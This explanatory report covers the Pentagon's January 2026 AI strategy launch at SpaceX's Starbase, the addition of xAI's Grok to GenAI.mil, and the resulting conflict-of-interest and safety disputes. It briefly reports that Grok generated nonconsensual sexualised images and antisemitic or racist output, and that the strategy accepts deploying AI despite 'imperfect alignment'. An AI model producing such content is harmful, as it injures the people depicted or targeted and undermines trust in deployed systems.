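# The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy launch at SpaceX's Starbase and the conflict-of-interest dispute over Elon Musk's xAI

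## Background: Musk, his companies and the Pentagon before January 2026

On 12 January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of artificial intelligence (AI). He spoke at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket factory and launch site in South Texas, where Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, introduced him. Hegseth said that Grok, the AI model of another Musk company, xAI, would join the military's AI platform. He also held up SpaceX as an example of the speed he wanted from the defense industry. Three days earlier, the Space Force had announced $739 million in launch orders for SpaceX. Critics saw a conflict of interest, or at least the appearance of one.

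Hegseth heads the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, so official documents give his title as secretary of war. Emil Michael is his under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer. A team in Michael's office built the AI platform that Grok was to join. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys and deploys AI for the department. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and xAI in 2023 and was chief executive of both at the time of the visit.

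### What the two companies sold to the government

SpaceX has almost no rival in launching rockets for the US government. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium- and heavy-lift missions in the National Security Space Launch programme, which puts military and spy satellites into orbit, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), an article on the company's IPO prospectus. It also flew all five US cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station for NASA that year. SpaceX also operates Starshield, a secure satellite network for national security customers based on technology from Starlink, its commercial internet service. Starshield's uses include target tracking, reconnaissance and early missile warning.

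SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that federal agencies accounted for about one-fifth of the company's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, or some $3.7 billion. That total includes a combined $3.2 billion from xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX did not yet own in 2025. Without them, and assuming that federal agencies bought almost nothing from either, the government's share of SpaceX's sales rises to about 24 per cent. The company also warned investors that its relations with agencies, and how favourable the climate is for government contracts, may depend on which party holds the presidency or Congress.

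xAI was a much newer supplier. Its product is Grok, which it sells to agencies in a version called Grok for Government, and its way into the Pentagon was one of four AI contracts that the department awarded in July 2025. The AI business was also losing a great deal of money: xAI and X together ran an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025.

On the day of Hegseth's speech, SpaceX and xAI were still separate private companies, both controlled by Musk. SpaceX bought xAI three weeks later, on 2 February 2026, in a deal that Gerut (2026) described as massive and unconventional in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. The separation matters for events in January because a stake in xAI was not yet a stake in SpaceX, and a launch order for SpaceX put no money into xAI, although Musk himself stood to gain through either company.

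### Starbase

Starbase lies at the southern tip of Texas, about 20 miles outside Brownsville and close to the Mexican border. SpaceX builds, tests and launches Starship there, the very large rocket Musk hopes will take people to Mars. Gonzalez and Vertuno (2025), in *Musk gets his Texas wish*, noted that the rocket programme at the site was under contract with both the Department of Defense and NASA. In January 2026, Starship was still in flight testing, and the SpaceX rockets certified for national security launches were the older Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy. The factory that Hegseth toured was therefore mostly used to build the company's next rocket.

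On 3 May 2025, people living around Starbase voted 212 to 6 to make it a city, according to The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX workers in South Texas vote yes to create City of Starbase* (2025). Of the 283 people eligible to vote, about two-thirds either worked for SpaceX or had already declared their support. The new city had about 500 residents on roughly 1.5 square miles, and SpaceX owned nearly all the houses in the old beach village beside its main building. Voters elected Bobby Peden, SpaceX's vice president of test and launch, as mayor, according to FOX 4's *SpaceX's Starbase becomes official Texas city*.

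In arguing for a city, SpaceX noted that it already managed the roads and utilities. Its local manager, Kathryn Lueders, said incorporation would make it easier to build homes and amenities for workers. Opponents worried about a company town, but their main concern was Boca Chica Beach, a public beach that has to close for launches and engine tests. SpaceX wanted the new city, rather than the county, to have the power to close it on weekdays.

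Musk told the crowd as he welcomed Hegseth that Starbase was "actually legally a city", according to the Department of War's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He added that it is on a public highway, so anyone can drive past and look at the rockets. That is true, but an official who speaks there is still SpaceX's guest in a way they would not be in most American cities.

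### Musk and the Trump administration

Musk came to the administration as its largest backer. He set up a political action committee, America PAC, in May 2024 and endorsed Donald Trump that July, after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Musk gave more than $290 million in political contributions for the 2024 election, according to Federal Election Commission filings reported by CNN (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*). About a quarter of a billion dollars went to America PAC, and most of the money supported Trump's election. The total also includes millions for groups backing other Republican candidates and cheques of $10,000 to dozens of state parties, so accounts that treat the whole sum as a gift to Trump's campaign are not quite right.

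After Trump took office in January 2025, Musk became a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may serve up to 130 days and keep outside business interests under looser ethics rules. He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's drive to cut federal spending, regulation and staff, and kept control of his companies throughout. In March 2025, while he was in government, his company xAI took over X, which he also controlled.

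Trump held a farewell ceremony for Musk in the Oval Office on 30 May 2025. Musk had already begun to attack the president's main tax and spending bill, and on 3 June he called it a "disgusting abomination". Two days later Trump threatened to cut Musk's federal contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American craft in service that could carry astronauts to the space station, but he soon took that back. Bloomberg reported that Trump's aides did not expect the president to cancel the contracts, and on 11 June Musk said that he regretted some of his posts.

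The truce lasted less than three weeks. On 27 June Musk gave $10 million to committees supporting Republicans in Congress and $5 million to Trump's own committee, MAGA Inc., and the next day he resumed his attacks on the bill. Trump responded on 30 June by threatening to have DOGE examine Musk's contracts. In July Musk proposed a new political party, and Trump called him "off the rails".

The Pentagon awarded xAI its AI contract that same month, and SpaceX kept flying nearly all of the larger military launches. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' story, in which the Pentagon's business with Musk rose and fell with his standing at the White House. It doesn't disprove that version, because the department could hardly have stopped using SpaceX's rockets in 2025, whatever the president thought of Musk.

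The two men made up gradually. On 6 August Trump said that Musk was a good person who had had a bad moment. On 21 September they shook hands and talked at the memorial service for the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and the White House shared posts about the meeting. On 4 November Trump gave a more substantial sign of reconciliation by again nominating Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk, to run NASA. He had dropped Isaacman's first nomination within hours of Musk's farewell in May. The reconciliation was well under way by the time Hegseth visited Texas, and *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) treated the trip as fresh evidence that Musk was back in favour.

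### A conflict of interest and the appearance of one

An official has a conflict of interest when he or she has a private interest that could affect an official decision or be affected by it. People often use the term more loosely, for any relationship between government and business that looks too close. An official can have a conflict without doing anything wrong. For example, an official who owns shares in a software firm and helps choose the department's software has a conflict even if the firm's product is the best on offer and the official never thinks about the shares. The usual remedies are to sell the shares or stay out of the decision.

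An official appears to have a conflict of interest when the circumstances would lead a reasonable person to doubt the official's impartiality, whether or not anyone broke a law. The doubt may prove groundless once the facts are known, but it does damage in the meantime, because losing bidders and taxpayers cannot know an official's motives and must judge by the circumstances they can see.

Any long business relationship also brings closeness. Military buyers visit factories, know the managers and praise good work in public, and officials in a programme that relies on one company for 11 launches out of 12 will know that company very well. This closeness can cause problems, for instance if the buyer becomes slow to look for alternatives, but it does not give any official a private stake in the outcome.

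From January to May 2025, Musk was a government official while also controlling companies that did business with the government, so a decision about SpaceX or xAI could have made him richer. In a letter to Hegseth on 10 September 2025, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether officials had discussed the xAI contract with Musk while he worked for the government, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. She also suggested that he and his companies "may be improperly benefitting" from access to Pentagon data he had gained through DOGE. She did not establish that either had happened.

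By January 2026 Musk had been out of government for more than seven months and had no official decisions to make. Any conflict of interest at the time of the speech would have to lie with serving officials who had a private interest in his companies. Financial records can largely settle whether any did. Whether Musk's donations, the reconciliation and the friendly visit to his factory created an appearance of favouritism is a matter of judgement.

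### GenAI.mil

The department launched GenAI.mil, the platform that Grok was to join, on 9 December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial AI models at work. The first model on it was Gemini for Government, a version of Google's Gemini. Google Cloud (2025) said that the CDAO had selected Gemini to be the first model and that the service would reach three million civilian and military personnel. Michael presented the platform at a conference the same day and said the department had "very little to show" for the past five years of work on AI.

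The launch version was for unclassified work. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), every tool on the platform is certified for "controlled unclassified information" (material that is not secret but that the government still restricts) and for Impact Level 5, the matching security grade for cloud services. Michael wanted to use the models at higher classification levels later.

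A place on GenAI.mil is valuable to an AI company because it puts the company's model in front of nearly the whole workforce at once. Hegseth pushed staff to use the platform, telling them in a message to "log in, learn it" and work it into their routines immediately (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

The department announced at the launch of GenAI.mil that more models would follow Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) listed four companies with CDAO contracts at that point: Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini was still the only one of their models in use on the platform when Hegseth arrived at Starbase five weeks later.

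## What happened at Starbase on 12 January 2026

Hegseth gave the Starbase speech at the end of a full day in Texas. A Department of War notice from the day before, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth to Travel to Brownsville and Fort Worth*, described it as his third major speech since taking office. It was also meant to follow up his address to defense executives at Fort McNair in autumn 2025.

Earlier on 12 January, Hegseth swore in Navy recruits in Irving, near Dallas, according to Blaze Media's *'Unleashing the warfighter'* (2026). He and John Cornyn, a Republican senator for Texas, also visited troops injured in the US raid on Venezuela at a military hospital in San Antonio, according to KSAT's *Hegseth, Cornyn visit BAMC to meet with troops injured in US raid* (2026). In the afternoon he spoke to about 800 workers at the Lockheed Martin plant in Fort Worth that assembles the F-35 fighter.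 KERA News (2026) reported that planning for the Fort Worth event went back to late December, before the Space Force announced SpaceX's launch orders on 9 January. This does not establish when the department chose Starbase.

The department scheduled the Starbase speech for about 6:40 p.m. and streamed it live. Musk first took Hegseth around the factory, where a Navy photographer pictured them together (Kubitza, 2026, *SW Arsenal of Freedom Tour*). Musk then introduced Hegseth to hundreds of SpaceX workers. According to the Department of War's transcript, Musk told them that manufacturing at scale was critical to America's strength and that SpaceX's purpose was to "make Star Trek real". He spoke of big spaceships carrying people to the moon, other planets and eventually other star systems, where they might meet aliens, but did not mention xAI, Grok or AI.

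Musk said that much of the Pentagon's senior leadership had come. Hegseth pointed out Emil Michael in the front row and said that many members of Congress were there. The local radio station KURV named Cornyn among the guests. The Daily Signal, whose reporter covered both Texas factory visits, wrote that the state's other senator, Ted Cruz, was also on the trip.

### The speech in order

Hegseth began by arguing that mergers since the end of the Cold War had left the defense industry in the hands of a few large contractors, and that new companies could hardly win any business. The department, he said, could no longer wait ten years for the large contractors to deliver systems that came in late and cost ten times what they should. A few hours earlier, according to Fort Worth Inc., he had praised the workers at Lockheed Martin, one of those contractors, and said he hoped the company would win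 "a lot" of future contracts.

He first announced that Michael would be the department's only chief technology officer. Next, he thanked Google for bringing Gemini to GenAI.mil, said that Grok would go live there "later this month", and thanked Musk and his team. He then launched the AI strategy, with its seven "pacesetting" projects. He named Cameron Stanley as the new head of the CDAO and went through six rules, covering speed, bureaucratic obstacles, computing power, talent, responsible AI and data.

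The rest of the speech covered how the department develops new technology in general. Hegseth abolished three councils and appointed Owen West to run the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the armed forces adopt commercial technology. He also gave the services 90 days to present plans for reorganising their laboratories and experimental units. Towards the end he praised Trump's proposed $1.5 trillion defense budget and described deals with private investors to secure critical minerals.

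Grok took up only a few sentences of the 45-minute event. The department's news story, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, opens with Stanley's appointment and mentions Grok only in the last paragraph. Hegseth said he was "excited to announce" the addition, but Bloomberg Government wrote that he had "confirmed" the department's plan, which suggests the plan was not new. Hegseth did not mention the worldwide outcry, then a few days old, over sexualised images Grok had made of people without their consent.

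### The AI strategy and its date

The strategy, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), is a six-page memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders and military commanders, stamped 9 January 2026 on its first page. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* says it was signed on 12 January, but that was the day Hegseth unveiled it. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for defense contractors, also dates the memo to 9 January, along with two other memos. One reorganises Advana, the department's data and analytics platform. The other reorganises the department's innovation offices and contains much of what Hegseth announced in the second half of the speech.

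Hegseth had therefore settled the strategy before he presented it at Starbase. The memo names neither Musk nor any AI company. Anything in the speech that singled out xAI or SpaceX was not in the written strategy.

At the centre of the strategy are the seven projects, which the memo calls "Pace-Setting Projects". Three are for combat:

- Swarm Forge brings elite military units together with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
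- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with some independence, to help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles, up to and including strikes on targets.
- Ender's Foundry improves the simulations that the military uses to prepare for enemies with AI of their own.

Two projects are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more active and less speculative, though the memo has little detail on how. The last two projects concern everyday work. Hegseth wants to offer GenAI.mil at every level of classification, and Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a method for building AI agents that do office tasks.

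Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, and to Michael. Users were to see a first demonstration by early July 2026. Hegseth also gave every military department, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the seven.

Hegseth told the Starbase audience that he was setting up a "barrier removal SWAT team" in Michael's office. It appears in the memo as the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. The board may waive "non-statutory" requirements, which are the department's own rules and any others that do not come from an act of Congress. The obstacles Hegseth wanted to address include slow contracting, testing and certification, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. Some of these procedures exist to catch faulty or insecure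 products, so the board's effect on safety depends on which ones it waives.

The strategy's most quoted line is in its rule on speed. Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and he said nearly the same at Starbase. He did not define alignment in either place. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. In that sense, Hegseth was telling staff to use AI before they could be sure it would behave as they wanted. Officials also use the word to mean agreement between offices, and in the speech the remark comes straight after a complaint about slow committees. The first meaning is more natural in an AI strategy, but he may have meant the second.

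In the memo, but not in the speech, Hegseth tells the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the department to get their newest models within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases, so a company that is slow to update its military version could lose business even if its model is good.

#### Responsible AI

Hegseth told the Starbase audience that "responsible AI" would now mean "objectively truthful" AI that staff use securely and within the law. He rejected "equitable AI" and said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". To apply this to procurement, the memo directed the CDAO to set benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days and required standard language allowing "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

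The second instruction matters to AI companies because many have usage policies that forbid things the law allows. Under the new language, the law, rather than the supplier's policy, would limit what the military does with a model. Holland & Knight warned contractors that this could conflict with common commercial safety guardrails.

Hegseth promised that Grok would be in use in January, but the benchmarks for objectivity required by the first instruction were not due until early April. The department therefore planned to add Grok before it was required to have a test for objectivity, which Hegseth had just made part of its definition of responsible AI. Gemini, which was already in use, had also been added before that deadline.

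#### Data

Hegseth gave every service and agency 30 days to send the CDAO a catalogue of its data. The CDAO can order the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines, and an office that refuses must justify its refusal to Michael within seven days. Parallel arrangements cover intelligence data. In the speech, Hegseth also threatened that if an office kept resisting, Feinberg could move or dismiss staff or withhold money, within the limits of the law.

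KRGV's *Hegseth calls for use of AI in defense department during Starbase visit* (2026) reported that data from intelligence databases would be fed into AI systems. That summarizes the aim fairly, but neither the speech nor the memo gives xAI or any other named company a right to the data. Companies are among the intended users, though. Hegseth complained that too much data was invisible to "operators, engineers and industry who could help us exploit it", and access to that data could be very valuable to an AI developer.

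### The appointments

Michael was already chief technology officer, a role that Hegseth noted Congress had given to Michael's office by law, but he would now have more control over the department's technology work. Hegseth abolished three councils that had shared in coordinating that work, and in their place Michael was to convene a "CTO Action Group" to help him make decisions and clear obstacles. He would also oversee the new board that could waive rules, receive monthly reports on the seven projects and hear from offices that refused to share data. Michael's shares in xAI are part of the conflict-of-interest dispute, and these powers make it more important to know when he held the shares and what he decided during that time.

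Stanley is an Air Force veteran who came to the CDAO from the private sector. Hegseth said that many members of his new team had given up well-paid careers at companies such as Amazon Web Services, Databricks, Palantir and Meta. His list did not include SpaceX or xAI.

West, a Marine veteran with a background in private investment, ran Hegseth's programme to expand the use of drones. He was to take over the DIU in March and report directly to Hegseth, while Michael's office would give the unit administrative support and keep its work in line with the department's priorities. West had also led DOGE's work at the department, which Hegseth called the most effective DOGE effort in the administration. Hegseth said it had saved "tens of billions of dollars" but did not explain the figure. West's DOGE role connects him to the cost-cutting drive that Musk led, but it does not show that West had a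 stake in Musk's companies.

### The parts that involved Musk and his companies

Two of the announcements named a Musk company as a supplier or partner. The addition of Grok to GenAI.mil was by far the more valuable of the two.

The other came in the passage on computing power, where Hegseth said that the department would work with Google, AWS, Oracle, SpaceX, Microsoft and others to build and power data centres on military land. The other four named companies run large cloud-computing businesses, while SpaceX's business was then rockets and satellites. Hegseth did not explain what SpaceX would contribute, and he announced no contract or sum of money, so the company gained little more than publicity from the mention.

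Hegseth also praised Musk at length. He said that winning required a new playbook and that Musk had written it: "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell". He wanted to clear away bureaucracy "Elon style, preferably with a chainsaw". He called the department's layers of committees the exact opposite of SpaceX and cited the company's willingness to learn from failure as an example to follow. When discussing recruitment, he named Musk first among business people "already in government", although Musk had left more than seven months earlier.

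He also cited SpaceX as a newcomer that the department had treated badly, saying that it and Palantir had had to sue just to get a chance to compete for contracts. To spare other companies that experience, he promised two clear ways in. One office would tell industry which military problems needed solving, and the DIU would help programme managers buy existing products.

Most of the other measures, including the data orders, the reorganisation of the laboratories and the minerals deals, had no special connection to Musk. Easier entry for new companies could help SpaceX in markets where it is still a newcomer, but would help it less in military launches, which it already dominates. The new rules for AI models could help xAI if it updates Grok quickly and places few limits on military use, and they would help any competitor that does the same.

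### The Arsenal of Freedom tour

Starbase was one stop on Hegseth's "Arsenal of Freedom" tour of defense and space companies, which began at a shipyard in Newport News, Virginia, on 5 January. According to the Department of War's *Hegseth Launches Multistate Tour in Support of Defense Industrial Base* (2026), the tour was planned as a month-long campaign to promote the rebuilding of the military. At his stops, Hegseth usually thanked the workers, told the industry to build faster and swore in recruits nearby.

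The first phase lasted seven and a half weeks. It ended in Arkansas on 27 February, by which time more than 260 recruits had taken the oath, according to Olay (2026) in *Hegseth Wraps Arsenal of Freedom Tour With Visit to Arkansas*. Besides the places in the table below, the tour went to Missouri.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Host | Main announcement or message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Newport News, Virginia | Shipyard | Start of the tour; no more rewards for delays and cost overruns |
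| By 9 January | Torrance, California | Divergent and Castelion | Visits to two younger manufacturers |
| 9 January | Long Beach, California | Rocket Lab | Larger and longer contracts for companies that deliver |
| 12 January | Fort Worth, Texas | Lockheed Martin | Every company should compete on equal terms |
| 12 January | Starbase, Texas | SpaceX | AI strategy, Grok on GenAI.mil, reorganisation and appointments |
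| 2 February | Merritt Island, Florida | Blue Origin | Space companies are central to national defense |
| 9 February | North Kingstown, Rhode Island | General Dynamics Electric Boat and Anduril | Speed and innovation |
| 9 February | Bath, Maine | General Dynamics Bath Iron Works | New battleships, with few details |
| About 23 February | Denver, Colorado | True Anomaly and Sierra Space | Smaller companies should be able to compete |
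| 27 February | Camden, Arkansas | General Dynamics and L3Harris | Build more weapons, faster |

Hegseth resumed the tour in the summer. He visited Oshkosh, a maker of military vehicles in Wisconsin, on 24 August (Calvi, 2026, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth visits Oshkosh Corp. in Wisconsin*) and Austin on 18 September (King, 2026, *U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth visits Austin during 'Arsenal of Freedom Tour'*).

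Hegseth's tour also stopped at other space companies, including Rocket Lab, whose Electron is the second most frequently launched American rocket, after SpaceX's, and Blue Origin, which builds the large New Glenn rocket. He told Blue Origin employees that their work was "a core function of the arsenal of freedom", according to Space Coast Daily's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Visits KSC, Blue Origin on Merritt Island* (2026). In Denver, he told the staff of True Anomaly, a small space-security company, that the department could not rely only on the big contractors, according to Olay's *Hegseth, Arsenal of Freedom Tour Talks Space, Administers Oath*.

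At the other stops, Hegseth does not appear to have announced from the stage that the Pentagon would adopt the host's product. Accounts of his visits to Newport News, Long Beach, Fort Worth, Merritt Island, Denver and Camden mention no such announcement. Most are short news stories that could have missed a minor announcement, but they would probably have reported a new purchase from the host. The closest parallel was at Rocket Lab, where Stars and Stripes (2026) quoted Hegseth promising "larger, longer and more predictable contracts to companies like this one", but that promise covered a whole class of companies and he named no product.

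The comparison is limited because many of the hosts were established suppliers. The military already flew the F-35, for example, so Hegseth had no need to announce its adoption in Fort Worth. Grok was not technically SpaceX's product, since xAI and SpaceX were still separate companies, but Musk ran both and was present when Hegseth thanked him for it.

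## The case for the venue and the case against it

Hegseth told the workers at Starbase that he could not think of "a more fitting venue" for setting out the future of technology at the department. He did not mention conflicts of interest, so the public defense of the event consists of the reasons he gave in the speech and the department's later statements about its AI suppliers.

### The department's case

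Hegseth blamed a Pentagon mistake for the trouble with the large defense contractors. According to the Department of War transcript, he said that a generation ago one of his predecessors gave a dinner speech, now known as the "Last Supper", that encouraged defense companies to merge. Hegseth said the mergers led to "soaring costs, sluggish delivery and stagnant innovation". He also thought the old way of buying weapons was arrogant, because officials assumed they could foresee how an invention would become a weapon decades later.

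SpaceX was Hegseth's main evidence that another way works. The company once had to sue for a chance to compete, and it now flies nearly all of the larger national security missions. Hegseth admired its pace, saying that at SpaceX "you iterate in terms of hours and days, maybe weeks", while Washington talks in months and years. He wanted the department to experiment constantly and to build what troops need "better, faster and cheaper".

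If the purpose was to change the Pentagon's habits, it made sense to take its leaders to a factory that works differently, and the lesson would be the same whoever owned it. The department can also point out that the tour included two of SpaceX's competitors. Large defense companies win orders so often that a secretary who avoided every company with a recent order would have few factories to visit.

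Some commentators praised Hegseth's speech. The Spectator Australia's *Hegseth's vision is more Starship Troopers than Starfleet Academy* (2026) called it "a serious speech by a serious man", though sometimes bogged down in organisational detail. The columnist also thought that Musk's time in Washington had clearly influenced Hegseth, and did not hold this against him. The department's case depends on the distinction between adopting a businessman's management ideas and awarding contracts to his companies.

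The department's case on Grok is that xAI was one supplier among several. Hegseth called xAI the "next" company to join GenAI.mil and promised that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every network, classified and unclassified. Lopez reported that a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the platform on the same day as Grok.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to a letter in which Warren (2026) questioned the agreements, the Pentagon said that having several suppliers would prevent "vendor lock", where a customer cannot easily switch. By this reasoning, adding Grok made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, because Gemini had previously been the only model on GenAI.mil.

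### Four charges against it

Different critics have made four separate charges about the visit and related business dealings, and proving one would not prove the others.

#### Musk's position won business for xAI

Elizabeth Warren has made this charge most directly. In September 2025 she wrote that the circumstances of xAI's contract raised questions about whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). While he was in government, Musk had access to sensitive contracting, national security and personnel data. Weeks after he left, xAI won a contract worth up to $200 million, although by some accounts the department had considered the company much later than its competitors. The charge could hold even if Musk gave no order, because officials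 who knew how close he was to the president could have favoured his company without being asked.

Warren's staff had set out a broader case in June 2025, before xAI won its contract. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) put the potential liability that Musk's companies had faced from pending enforcement actions at $2.37 billion or more, and said that many of those actions had since stalled or ended. Her staff conceded that not everything on their list broke federal law. In many cases they accused Musk of violating norms, and in others they thought he might have broken the law that bars federal employees from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest.

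The Democracy Defenders Fund, a left-leaning watchdog group, asked the Office of Government Ethics to investigate whether Musk had broken conflict-of-interest laws. According to a summary in beSpacific's *Report*, the group counted $6.3 billion in new SpaceX deals during his time in government. Its executive chair, Norm Eisen, said Musk's conduct raised "profound questions about conflicts that demand answers".

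Musk left government in May 2025, so the conflict-of-interest charge over later decisions has to rest on his favour with Trump instead of his office. Novelly (2026), in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms*, quoted a former Pentagon official who saw "enough questionable appearances" in Musk's political influence and SpaceX's contracts to justify finding out what had happened. A charge based on favour is harder to prove or disprove because favour leaves fewer records than a government job.

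In autumn 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons, with roles for Musk and for Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, reported that both men's companies could benefit from the study's recommendations. The autumn appointment cannot explain the January decision, but it revives the original complaint that Musk advises the government while selling to it.

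#### Hegseth promoted a contractor on its own premises

This charge rests mainly on timing. The IBTimes UK headline *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* paired the visit with the launch orders. Named critics have backed this charge less than the other three, and neither of the two letters senators wrote about Grok in 2026 mentions the launch orders. News accounts have mostly put the two events side by side and left readers to draw the conclusion.

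The objection to the venue can be serious even without a secret deal. Praise from a defense secretary is valuable to a company because investors, foreign governments and the department's buyers all hear it. At Starbase, Hegseth praised SpaceX throughout and ended with "God bless this company that you've built". Officials who later choose between SpaceX and a competitor will know what the secretary thinks of it. A losing bidder who saw the speech, three days after the $739 million announcement, might reasonably wonder whether the next competition would be fair.

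#### Officials had money at stake

The accusation here is against serving officials, above all Emil Michael. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reported, citing ethics filings, that he still owned part of xAI when the department signed another agreement with the company on 22 December 2025, and that he divested his stake on 9 January. It also covered the concerns of legal experts, including Richard Painter, who was an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House.

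The concern is that an official in Michael's position could gain from a decision by his own office, which built GenAI.mil. That would be a problem even if Musk had never spoken to anyone at the Pentagon about Grok.

#### The department set safety and security objections aside

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made this charge within days of the speech. In *Grok's Record of Sexual Exploitation and Ongoing International Investigations Should Disqualify It*, J.B. Branch, who works on technology companies for the group, called the Pentagon's choice of Grok "a national security disgrace". Branch argued that an AI system that cannot meet basic safety standards should not have access to classified or sensitive data. GenAI.mil was for unclassified work at the time, but Hegseth had just promised to put leading models on the classified networks as well.

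Public Citizen and its allies were campaigning against Grok before the Starbase announcement. They wrote to the White House Office of Management and Budget in August and October 2025 to ask the government to suspend its use of Grok. In early 2026, more than 30 organisations and AI experts asked the budget office to withdraw it, according to Public Citizen's *New Letter Warns Next Grok 'Mistake' Could Be Leaked National Security Files*. Public Citizen spoke out again when The Wall Street Journal reported in February that officials had warned about Grok before the Pentagon approved it for classified use.

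Public Citizen also filed freedom of information requests to find out whether the government had followed its own rules when it approved Grok. It sent the requests to the budget office and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, so any records released may cover Grok's approval for civilian agencies more than its use by the military.

The safety charge against Grok does not depend on who owns xAI. Some critics suspect that the department overlooked Grok's problems because it was Musk's model, but they would need evidence of his influence as well as evidence that the model was unsafe to show that.

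### The senators' letters

Democratic senators put many of these complaints to Hegseth in three letters. Warren wrote the first on 10 September 2025, four months before the Starbase launch, and requested answers by 24 September. She asked about any discussions with Musk, whether the xAI contract had gone through a "DOGE review", what work it covered, and how it differed from the other AI companies' contracts. She also asked how the department would use Grok and who would be accountable if that use led to security or operational failures, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025).

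Warren acknowledged that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had won similar contracts but called xAI's "uniquely troubling". Her press secretary said she had not written to Hegseth about the other three, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

The second letter was a direct response to Starbase. Jon Ossoff, Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Richard Durbin, John Hickenlooper and Raphael Warnock wrote on 9 February 2026 about Hegseth's "recent announcement at SpaceX" and asked for a reply by 2 March. The text, from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), covers four subjects:

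- **Rules:** what guidance and restrictions the department had for its use of AI, and whether it would revise them as it added models.
- **Content:** how it would reduce the risk of antisemitic, racist or sexual output from Grok, and whether it had reviewed earlier incidents and compared Grok with other systems before the announcement.
- **Privacy:** how it would protect service members' data, given Hegseth's promise in the speech to open up data for AI.
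- **Access:** whether X or any other outside party could see what staff typed into Grok and what it produced. SpaceX had bought xAI a week earlier, so the senators also asked how the department would deal with possible access by a company that was already a defense contractor.

The six senators' letter supports the safety charge, but it is not an accusation of favouritism. The senators mentioned SpaceX, but they did not name Musk, ask whether he had influenced the choice of Grok, or object to Hegseth speaking at a contractor's site.

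Warren's second letter came on 15 March 2026, after reports that the department had agreed to let xAI into classified systems despite concerns at other agencies. Warren (2026) made ten requests and set a deadline of 30 March. She asked for the agreement and all the department's communications about it with Musk, his representatives and xAI's employees. Most of the other requests concerned safety: protection against leaks and cyberattacks, the department's response to the agencies' warnings, what testing it had done, and whether Grok might contribute to mistakes in choosing targets. The letter combines charges about influence and safety, but only the request for communications could produce direct evidence of Musk's influence.

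No reply to any of the three letters appears to be public. When DefenseScoop asked about the first, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that "the department responds directly to the author" of congressional correspondence, so it may have answered privately. In her 6 July 2026 letter about the eight companies, Warren complained of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers". She was following up a different letter, of 23 March, but she also asked how xAI's February agreement differed from the newer agreements, which suggests that she had still not received the copy she requested in March.

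### Dependence on a few suppliers

A third view is that the Pentagon relies too heavily on a few companies, whatever anyone's motives. Clayton Swope, who studies space policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Novelly that people inside the Pentagon had long been "very uncomfortable with reliance on one vendor". SpaceX carried out nearly 94 per cent of American orbital launches in 2025 and roughly 90 per cent in 2026 up to early November. Novelly reported that the government has no replacement for SpaceX on critical military and space missions and probably won't have one for years.

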